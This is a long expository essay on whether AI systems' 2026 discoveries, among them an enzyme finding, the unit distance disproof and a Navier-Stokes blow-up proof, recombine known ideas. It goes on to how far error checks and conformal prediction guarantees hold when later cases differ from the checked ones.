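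Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

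Mestre does not accuse the company of taking his work deliberately, and he concedes in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, "I cannot demonstrate that." He offers two explanations. Information about his work may have reached the model through training, or, as he now thinks more likely, people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Searching the training set could not confirm the second explanation, because it does not involve training data. It seems plausible because the preprint's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, and Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes to search.

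The best evidence that the discovery came from the data is in the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. It reports that the session records show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, and it links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The researchers also gave the sequences to seven Anthropic models. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model detected the repeats in only 32% of attempts, often because it never read a long enough stretch to see two of them. A model merely recalling Mestre's drafts would have depended less on how much DNA it read.

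But this test gave the models the right sequences, so it doesn't show whether knowledge from a draft helped Claude earlier, when it had to decide which of thousands of enzymes to examine more closely. A session record contains only what the model wrote, which may not include everything that influenced that choice.

Independent discovery is also quite possible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar arrays next to a different family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. Such arrays were already in public databases, so two groups could find them without any contact.

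A second overlap came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to show that vaults, hollow protein structures known from animal cells, can also form from proteins of bacteria and their viruses. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Mestre said he had been using Claude to develop software for modelling how such proteins assemble, and that he called the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denied any influence. Two overlaps with one researcher are more surprising than one, but biologists had already published vault-like gene sequences from simple organisms, so anyone in the field could have thought of testing them.

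### What would count against recombination?

If any ingredient shared with earlier work counts as recombination, no output could refute the claim that models only recombine. Even when a search by every available method finds no source for a new proof, someone who believes the claim can still point to parts that the proof shares with earlier work. Each step of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so every proof combines known parts. The claim also doesn't distinguish a language model from Newton, whose law of gravitation would count as recombination because he built on Kepler's ellipses.

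The claim that an output recombines training material is testable only if someone specifies the parts and limits the ways of joining them before anyone sees the output, as Kamb and Ganguli did for images. For proofs, one could list the known lemmas (proved statements that serve as steps in larger proofs) and set a maximum number that a recombination may join. A proof that joins two lemmas from the same field is plainly a recombination. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the limit. With 100,000 lemmas, there are 10¹⁰ ordered pairs and 10²⁵ sequences of five. If the limit is fifty, hardly any proof is excluded, and calling one a recombination explains little about how the model found that particular sequence. People have to agree on the limit first, as they do on the number of attempts in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

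Withholding a body of work from training is a more direct test. In the weather experiment with FourCastNet, the model could not forecast strong cyclones when all of them were removed from its training data, but it could when only those from one ocean were removed. For mathematics, researchers could choose a known theorem and train three models, one on everything, one without the theorem and all work that relies on it, and one without an equal amount of unrelated text, to check whether losing that much text does damage by itself. If only the second model fails to prove the theorem, the missing work made the difference. If the second model succeeds, it did not need the missing work, though how much this shows depends on what the researchers removed.

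| Removed from training | What a success would rule out |
|---|---|
| The theorem, its proof and all restatements | The model recalled the proof |
| Also every other use of the proof's main idea | The model carried the idea over from another problem |
| Also the field in which the idea arose | The model built the idea from that field's own tools |

A model that succeeded in the last row would still have had logic, algebra and the rest of mathematics to work with. But anyone who called its proof a recombination would have to say which of the remaining parts it combined, and others could then remove those too.

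Training a leading model three times is very expensive, and removing the right documents is difficult because later work often uses a theorem without naming it. A training cutoff excludes some documents without extra training runs. If a problem was still unsolved at the cutoff, and the model had no access to newer material while it worked, it cannot have recalled the proof. But the cutoff does not exclude the proof's main idea if that had already appeared elsewhere.

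A cutoff would not help much in the enzyme dispute. Mestre says he has worked with Anthropic's models constantly for three years, and a model from before then would probably be too weak to repeat the search, so its failure would prove nothing. An outside auditor could instead search Claude's training data for passages from his drafts. Word matching works well for this, but it would miss a summary that a person or a model had written from the drafts.

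## Are AI-made mathematical discoveries recombinations of known ideas?

Mathematicians can read an AI-made proof, list the ideas it uses and say which of them they had seen before. To compare their judgments, we need finer categories than "recombination" and "something new". Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which OMEGA adapted for its three kinds of problem.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new things within a conceptual space, which is a set of ideas and the rules for producing more of them. Someone who composes another fugue is exploring. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas they previously excluded. For example, non-Euclidean geometry appeared when mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. To classify a proof, we can ask which sources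 it joins, whether the existing rules already allowed it, and which rule it dropped. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid does better if the unit is a longer distance that occurs in many directions. The number 1105, for instance, is a sum of two squares in four ways:

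1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24².

Each way of writing 1105 as a sum of two squares gives eight steps between grid points, because the two numbers can be swapped and either can be negative. The four ways together give 32 different steps of length √1105. In a very large grid of n points, nearly every point has 32 others at this distance, which makes about 16n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105, about 33, makes this distance one unit.

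This works because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes is one more than a multiple of four. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps but also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger. Erdős showed that such grids have n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

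On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. According to the company, the general-purpose model had no special training for mathematics and no outside program directing its search, and it produced the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof a few pages long, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote it.

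### The shadow of a many-dimensional lattice

An easier construction shows why extra dimensions help. It uses a starting point and ten directions in the plane. Each selection of directions leads to a point, reached by taking one step of length one in each selected direction. For almost any choice of the ten directions, the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections lead to different points. Each point is one unit away from ten others, because adding or dropping a single step moves it by one unit. That makes 5,120 pairs at distance one, while a 32-by-32 grid with unit spacing has 1,984. The points are a projection of the corners of a ten-dimensional cube onto the plane. With d directions there are n = 2ᵈ points, each with d neighbours, so the number of neighbours per point grows only as fast as log n. To refute Erdős's conjecture, that number has to grow like a power of n.

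The model achieved this with number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b, where i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5,

which is a step of length exactly one. In the larger fields used here, each number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and a single ordinary prime can split into f such pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2ᶠ combinations, and higher powers or additional primes give more. Only some of the combinations produce usable steps, but in suitable fields at least uᶠ of them have length one in all f coordinates at once, for some fixed u.

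The points are members of a lattice in the field, a regular grid in many dimensions, whose coordinates all have size at most R. The construction keeps only one coordinate of each, which is its shadow in the plane. Suppose that any two lattice points differ by at least s in some coordinate, and that v measures how thinly the lattice is spread. Alon and colleagues show that

number of points ≤ Bᶠ, with B = 9R²/s²,

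2 × number of pairs ≥ Aᶠ, with A = πuR²/(4vs²).

The number of pairs is therefore at least about the number of points raised to the power log A / log B, and this power doesn't change as f grows. It is greater than 1 if A is greater than B, which requires u to exceed 36v/π, or about 11.5v.

The remaining step is to find fields with larger and larger f in which u, v and s stay fixed. In many families of fields, the lattice becomes too thin as f grows. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields, each field containing the one before, that avoid this problem. A tower is infinite if its symmetries need d generators and satisfy at most d²/4 independent relations. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, d is 5 and there are at most 6 relations, just within the limit of 6.25.

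Their example gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). But ScienceAlert reports that his arrangement only starts to improve on earlier ones when the number of points reaches around 10 to the power of two million.

### Which part was new?

Most of the parts were already known. Erdős's grid is the case f = 1. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument with small primes to study a different question about number fields. Hendrik Lenstra had built codes from infinite towers, and others had used the towers to pack spheres in many dimensions. Alon and colleagues identify the novel ingredient as letting the size of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

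Sawin explains why this step was hard to see. Someone generalising the grid would naturally replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of another fixed field, then let the set of points grow. But every fixed field gives the same rate of growth as Erdős's grid, so trying several would not suggest that a sequence of ever larger fields might help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded size. He also thought of using larger and larger fields, but he considers them daunting to work with because so many quantities change at once.

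By Boden's first test, the proof is a combination of ideas whose sources we can name. The other two tests depend on how we define the conceptual space, just as the convex hull test for interpolation depends on the choice of representation. If the space contains lattices from all number fields, the model explored it, but if one of its rules was to fix the field before letting the set of points grow, the model dropped that rule. Arul Shankar's description favours the second reading. He notes that Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, whereas the new proof fixes the primes and varies the field. However, coding theorists had dropped the same rule decades earlier, so the change was new to this problem but not to mathematics.

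### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure the difficulty of a proof that avoids such labels. Imagine the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, written as k bits. An expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the next to generalise the standard construction. Sawin suggested a further one, to try a sequence of fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small.

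Gowers guesses the whole series is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought surprising new tools into the subject, would have needed a much longer one. He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

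The value of a hint is easier to see in hindsight. Gowers admits that he never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, so even "look for a counterexample" would have been a substantial hint for him. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof at OpenAI's request, calls it clever and natural. He compares it with the short arguments that solved a few well-known problems after years of failed attempts. He suspects that such problems stay unsolved because the people working on them share a mistaken belief, or because the solution needs ideas from an area they don't know. Shankar goes further and says that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". The mathematicians largely agree about what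 was already known, but they differ in how much importance they give to the choice of what to try.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some evidence that the solution could be reached from the existing literature. It describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. Google had released a preview of the model before May, so its training data presumably did not include the solution. But whoever chose the problem already knew that the conjecture was false, and choosing it was a kind of hint.

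### Sums and products

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, four mathematicians used the same idea to disprove another conjecture. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, including each number with itself, gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them in pairs gives 42 different products. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 give only 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that as a set of N numbers gets larger, at least one of these two counts must grow almost as fast as N².

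Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, construct large sets of N numbers whose counts of distinct pairwise sums and products are both below N^(2−c), where c is a fixed positive number. They multiply every member of one set, which resembles a run of whole numbers, by every member of another, which resembles a run of powers. With ordinary numbers this reduces the counts only slightly, because powers are thinly spread. In a large number field, units can replace the powers. A unit is an integer of the field whose inverse is also an integer of the field, such as 1 + √2, whose inverse is √2 − 1. If the field grows along with the set, there are enough units to keep both counts small.

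The four mathematicians write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to reconsider whether large number fields could give a disproof. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro early on, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma, but the other main ideas were their own. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, later proved that constructions of this type cannot work in any fixed field, so the growing field was essential here too.

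Experts who already knew the theory of number fields solved a second famous problem soon after learning from the unit distance result that this approach could work. This later solution is better evidence of originality than a reader's first impression of the proof, because a lucky combination with no wider use would have settled only one question. The experts may have gained confidence in the approach more than a new concept, since the word "revisit" suggests that someone had considered it before.

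### When a fluid breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid such as water change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The term νΔu represents viscosity, the friction inside the fluid that smooths out its motion, and f is an outside force. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official statement of the problem accepts a blow-up under a smooth outside force as a solution, but many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem.

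OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of blow-up that depends on an outside force. The company also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports how the system worked. Nearly 100 copies of a model, called agents, first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean.

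By Gowers's measure, if each of 10,000 agents followed a different series of hints, together they would cover every series of 13 bits. This suggests that a large enough group can do without some of the judgement that one mathematician would need to decide where to look.

The approach using an outside force also built on earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups in related equations, using forces that were not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended this programme to smooth forces with extensive help from AI models. By August 2026 they had reached the Euler equations, and Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) lists the work of both pairs.

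Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company denies that its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work in advance. Even if the denial is true, the rumours were a useful hint that such problems could now be solved.

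Mathematicians could not readily say whether the method was new. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believed the 166-page proof for this prize problem was correct but found it very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before mathematicians could learn much from it. They could judge the unit distance proof much more quickly because its simplified version took only a few pages.

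Others have started to work with the result. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) refers to particular sections and appendices of OpenAI's manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) also cites older research on waves in sheared flows and on equations with more than one solution. The surrounding tools therefore look at least partly familiar, although readers cannot tell from a list of references which step in a proof was original.

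On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up without any outside force. In *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, Faisal (2026) reports that AI helped throughout, but that the two had not yet released a numerical calculation the proof depends on. At the end of the month, Pagel still described the result as a claim.

### How search leaves the training data behind

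A model's first suggestions may resemble its training data, but the result of a search doesn't have to. In each round of the search, the model proposes variants of a candidate, such as a computer program, an automatic checker scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. The scores don't depend on how closely a candidate resembles the training data. After enough rounds, the model may be modifying candidates unlike anything that existed when it was trained.

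Checking along the way also makes rare successes feasible. The earlier ten-step task, with a 10% chance of success at each step, took ten billion attempts on average. If a checker confirms each step before the model begins the next, each step takes ten attempts on average, and the whole task takes about a hundred.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go in this way. It was given only the rules and began by playing at random. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and training adjusted the network to match the results of the search and predict the winner. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could not have been interpolating between human games, because it was trained without any. By Boden's tests it was exploring, because the rules of Go stayed fixed.

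Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the loop to computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system runs and scores each new version. One search found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49 (7 × 7). The multi-agent systems of 2026, such as *Stellar Colosseum*, extend the approach from programs to arguments, so they need a way to judge partial proofs, which is harder than counting multiplications.

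A search with a numerical score would probably not have found the unit distance counterexample. Every fixed field gives the same rate of growth, so the scores would not have led the search towards larger fields. Even Sawin's version gives extra pairs only when there are far too many points for a computer to count them. The model had to recognise from an argument that the construction would work. Shankar reports that the model moved quickly through many ideas in its written reasoning, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. This process also resembles a search, but one guided by the model's own judgement instead of an outside checker.

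Ord's idea of hyperpolation also fits evolution. When a mutation duplicates a gene, the spare copy can begin to vary on its own, so organisms can differ in a direction in which their ancestors did not. Natural selection acts on these changes without any prediction of their effects, because the organisms that carry them either thrive or die out. Similarly, a search with a checker can test candidates without predicting which will work. In Ord's example of the ripples, someone who can measure away from the line can find out what happens there instead of having to choose among the functions that fit.

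The search still needs useful proposals, because random changes would almost never produce a long proof. The model's training therefore still matters, even when the result is far from anything in the training data.

### What Ord and Tao said, and what followed

In 2024, Ord remarked that no foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, had produced new results. Google DeepMind's FunSearch was already a possible exception. In late 2023, it had used a language model to write programs, one of which found a set of 512 points for the cap set problem in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Whether this contradicts Ord depends on whether the credit goes to the model or to the search around it. The unit distance result avoids that ambiguity, since by OpenAI's account it involved no outside search.

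Pagel counts 13 famous problems that people claimed to have solved in 2026, all with AI's help. From 2015 to 2025, people claimed to have solved about three a year, all without AI. Her count starts from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and includes unconfirmed claims, but the change is too large for the list to explain.

In 2025, Terence Tao said in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that AI "really struggles" outside the literature and its training data. He could have meant that models struggle to reach unpublished results, a claim that became outdated the following year. He could also have meant that they struggle when the literature lacks the necessary tools. The unit distance proof doesn't contradict that claim, because its main tools were all in the literature. The Navier–Stokes proof might contradict it, but mathematicians would first have to understand the proof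 well enough to separate its new tools from its old ones.

The case for recombination is strong for the one major result that experts have analyzed in detail. Recombination also describes much admired human work, including the short solutions to old problems that Litt mentions. But that description leaves out what people found difficult, which was believing that number fields of growing size had anything to do with points in the plane.

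The evidence against a new theory is just as strong for that result. Thomas Bloom points out that it contains no powerful new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Gowers was relieved because the result was a counterexample rather than a proof. Since then, AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of major conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that OpenAI's October release included two on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and formulating definitions soon.

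Among Pagel's examples, the closest to a new theory is a candidate quantum theory of gravity that a Stanford physicist posted in November, after developing it over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The physicist directed the work, and physicists still have to test the theory. In mathematics, Pagel thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost certainly contains new connections between fields, or even new techniques, but no one has found them yet. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether the model went beyond recombining what it had learned.

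## What does a record of checked cases say about cases unlike them?

People who use AI models have to decide every day whether to rely on an answer, often with only a record of earlier checked answers to go on. How useful that record is depends much more on how people chose the cases to check and where the next case comes from than on whether the next case lies inside the convex hull of the training data.

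### Why random checks work outside the hull

Suppose a model has labelled 100,000 scans for a hospital, and specialists check 1,000 of them, picked by lottery. Each label is right or wrong before the draw. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing none of them would be about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 23,000. A spotless record is therefore strong evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. To find the limit of what it shows, we look for the error rate p at which a spotless record would happen only 5% of the time:

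(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.3%.

The error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate, more than 95% of draws would have included at least one error. As a rule of thumb, if n random checks turn up no errors, the rate is below 3/n with the same confidence. Showing that a model errs less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million checks without an error.

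The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels in a scan or on the training data. It would be the same even if all 100,000 scans lay outside the hull of the training set, as Balestriero and colleagues would expect. Their result therefore doesn't undermine ordinary test scores. It also doesn't support trusting a model in a new domain, because the successes they cite were on new images from the same sources as the training images.

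The bound holds only if the specialists don't use the checks to train or choose the model. If twenty models all have an error rate of 0.3% and each faces its own 1,000 random checks, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no errors by luck. The bound also applies only to the average error rate. A model could satisfy it and still miss every case of a disease found in 0.2% of scans.

### When later cases differ from the checks

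Now suppose that 5% of later scans come from a new type of scanner and lie outside the support of the process that supplied the checks. The checks contain no information about these scans, so the model could be wrong about all of them. The bound on the overall error rate becomes

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%.

Even a million error-free checks of the old kind would lower it only to 5.0%. The true error rate may be tiny, since the model may handle the new scanner well, but we can't tell that from the record.

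The checks can also include every kind of case in the wrong proportions. Suppose children make up 1% of the checks, and then a children's clinic adopts the model, so that they make up 90% of later use. Statisticians can correct for this by giving each check a weight w, which is the share of its kind in later use divided by its share in the checks. A child's scan gets a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90, and an adult's gets 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for how many unweighted checks would be worth as much:

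n̂ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For ten children and 990 adults, this is 1,000² / 81,010, or about 12. Nearly all the useful information comes from the ten children, and ten error-free checks show only that the error rate for children is below 26%.

| Later use | Bound after 1,000 error-free checks | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Same process as the checks | 0.3% | More checks of any kind |
| 5% from outside the support | 5.3% | Checking or excluding the new kind |
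| 90% from a kind that made up 1% of the checks | About 23% | More checks of that kind |

The last bound also assumes that the clinic's patients resemble the ten children in the checks. If all ten were teenagers and the clinic treats mainly newborns, "children" was the wrong category.

### A bound with a hidden term

Assuming the worst about every unfamiliar case is very cautious. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead measure how much the new cases differ from the old ones. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of one group of people and then used by someone else. For a model h that chooses between two answers, they prove that

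error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ,

apart from an allowance for estimating d from samples.

Any two models disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones. The distance term, ½d, is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair in the class of models under consideration. Estimating it requires only a batch of inputs from each domain, without the correct answers. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier gets 30% of each batch wrong, ½d is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4, which adds 40 percentage points to the bound.

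The term λ is the combined error on old and new cases of h*, the model in the class for which that combined error is lowest. The proof compares h with h*. On the old cases, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. How often they disagree on the new cases differs from how often they disagree on the old ones by at most ½d. Adding the error of h* on the new cases then gives the bound.

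Data from the old domain cannot reveal λ. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, but one records disease as 1 and the other records it as 0. A model that is always right at the first hospital is always wrong at the second. Its error on the old domain is zero, and the distance between the domains is also zero because the inputs are identical. But λ is 1, because any model's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1. Something similar happens when a new treatment helps patients with the same symptoms live longer. Detecting the change requires correct answers from the new domain.

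Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases that interest them, as when email users generally agree on what counts as spam. That belief is reasonable, but it comes from outside the data. The bound can also be far above the true error rate. If someone tests an addition program on numbers below 1,000 and then uses it on larger ones, a classifier can perfectly separate the tested inputs from the new ones. With a flexible enough class of models, ½d is then 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate, even though the program may never make a mistake.

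### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

A method can also return a set of possible answers and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, does this for any model. Suppose a model predicts a number. We take 99 cases that it did not train on, measure the size of its error on each, and use the 90th smallest error as a margin on both sides of every new prediction. If a new case comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that it ranks in the smallest 90 and the right answer falls within the margin. By the same reasoning, the tenth of ten random numbers had a one-in-five chance of falling outside the span of the first nine.

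The guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases was equally likely. It holds outside the hull and even for a bad model, which gets a wide margin. But it guarantees only an average hit rate. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a method can reach 90% by covering every familiar kind of case and failing on all the others. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that the guarantee also averages over the calibration samples a user might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true hit rate of one user's margin typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

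Tibshirani and colleagues show that a change in the inputs can lower the hit rate of a model's prediction intervals. They used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils (sections of aircraft wings) and fitted a linear model with five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, intervals designed to contain the right value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favour certain values of two inputs, without changing how the noise depended on the inputs, the hit rate fell to 82.2%.

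*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains such failures with two groups of cases, where the group with smaller errors is more common in the calibration data than among later cases. If 90% of the calibration cases are easy, with errors of at most 1, and the other 10% are hard, with larger errors, the margin is about 1. If half of the later cases are hard, the hit rate is about 50%.

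Weighting the errors corrects this if the weights are known. With exact weights, the hit rate for the airfoils rose to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split. The method also adds an infinitely large error, with the new case's weight, to allow for an error bigger than any so far. If the model at the children's clinic predicted a number, a new child would have a weight of 90 and all the earlier checks together would have 1,000, so the infinite error would have 90/1,090, or about 8%, of the total weight. A 90% guarantee would still be possible, but a 95% guarantee would need an infinite margin. This failure is safe because users can see that the prediction is useless.

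No weights can correct for a kind of case that never appears among the checks, and the theorem excludes this situation. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that estimated weights become unstable even when the ranges of checked and new cases overlap slightly. Their method finds the region where the overlap is reliable and applies the correction only there. In tests on predicting molecular properties, it cut the shortfall in the hit rate by more than half compared with existing methods. It gives no guarantee for molecules outside that region.

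Without a correction, a model's hit rate can fall sharply on cases unlike those already checked. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target hit rate of 90%. Four of them met the target on test patients from the original dataset. On a second group of patients, which served as a stress test, all five had hit rates between 20% and 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers, disease and no disease.

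Weighting also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so it would not help with the two hospitals that code disease in opposite ways. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) drops this assumption but allows some loss of coverage. The loss is at most a weighted average of total variation distances, each of which measures how much the distribution of the model's errors changes when the new case trades places with an earlier one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical processes and 1 for processes that never produce the same outcome. Users cannot compute this limit without knowing something about the errors on new cases, which they are trying to find out. *JAWS* (2022) notes that weighting has no such loss but handles fewer kinds of change.

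*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) fills in the missing answers with the model's own guesses. Its guarantee depends on how well the model did on the old cases and how far the inputs of each class have shifted. On standard image collections, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but returned larger sets of answers.

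*C-GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment with a small language model calibrated for an 88% hit rate on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On other material, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the hit rate stayed well above a lower limit that drops as the total variation distance from GSM8K grows. This gives limited reassurance because GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond have no questions in common. The distance between them as texts is therefore 1, and at that distance the limit allows any hit rate. Getting a smaller distance requires comparing summaries of the questions, and these are not guaranteed to preserve what makes the questions hard.

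### Warning users about extrapolation

Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that AI systems report every extrapolation to the people it affects. The report would include how far the case lies outside the hull of the training data and in which features, and cases far outside would go to a human expert. In the three datasets they examined, the share of test cases outside the hull was 52% for census records used to predict income, 54% for credit-risk data and 15% for the health records of veterans with HIV. For 7% of the people in the census data, the training set contained nobody with the same gender, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work.

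One of the veterans, called Bob, shows why a physician might want such a report. Bob is 59 and seriously underweight, and he has almost no kidney function. The nearest weighted average of training patients is a 54-year-old of normal weight with healthy kidneys. A model's prediction for Bob therefore relies on patients who were much less ill.

Yet the physician could not learn this from the reported distance. Bob's distance from the hull is 189, and the published values reproduce that figure only if one combines the raw numbers without adjusting for their units. Calculated this way, a difference in platelet count (256 against 133) makes up 42% of the squared distance. His creatinine, a blood marker of kidney failure, is ten times that of the nearest average (10.9 against 1.1), but it makes up only 0.3%. Changing the units would change how far outside the hull Bob seems to be and which features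 seem responsible.

People would soon ignore a warning that appeared on half of all cases, and with full-size photographs it would appear on every case. Yousefzadeh and Cao don't report whether predictions were worse outside the hull, although their data would allow the comparison. About 31,000 of the veterans in the test set were outside, which is plenty to measure an error rate. A measured error rate for patients as unusual as Bob would be more useful to a physician than knowing only that the model is extrapolating. Even that rate would apply only to patients drawn from the same process as the test set.

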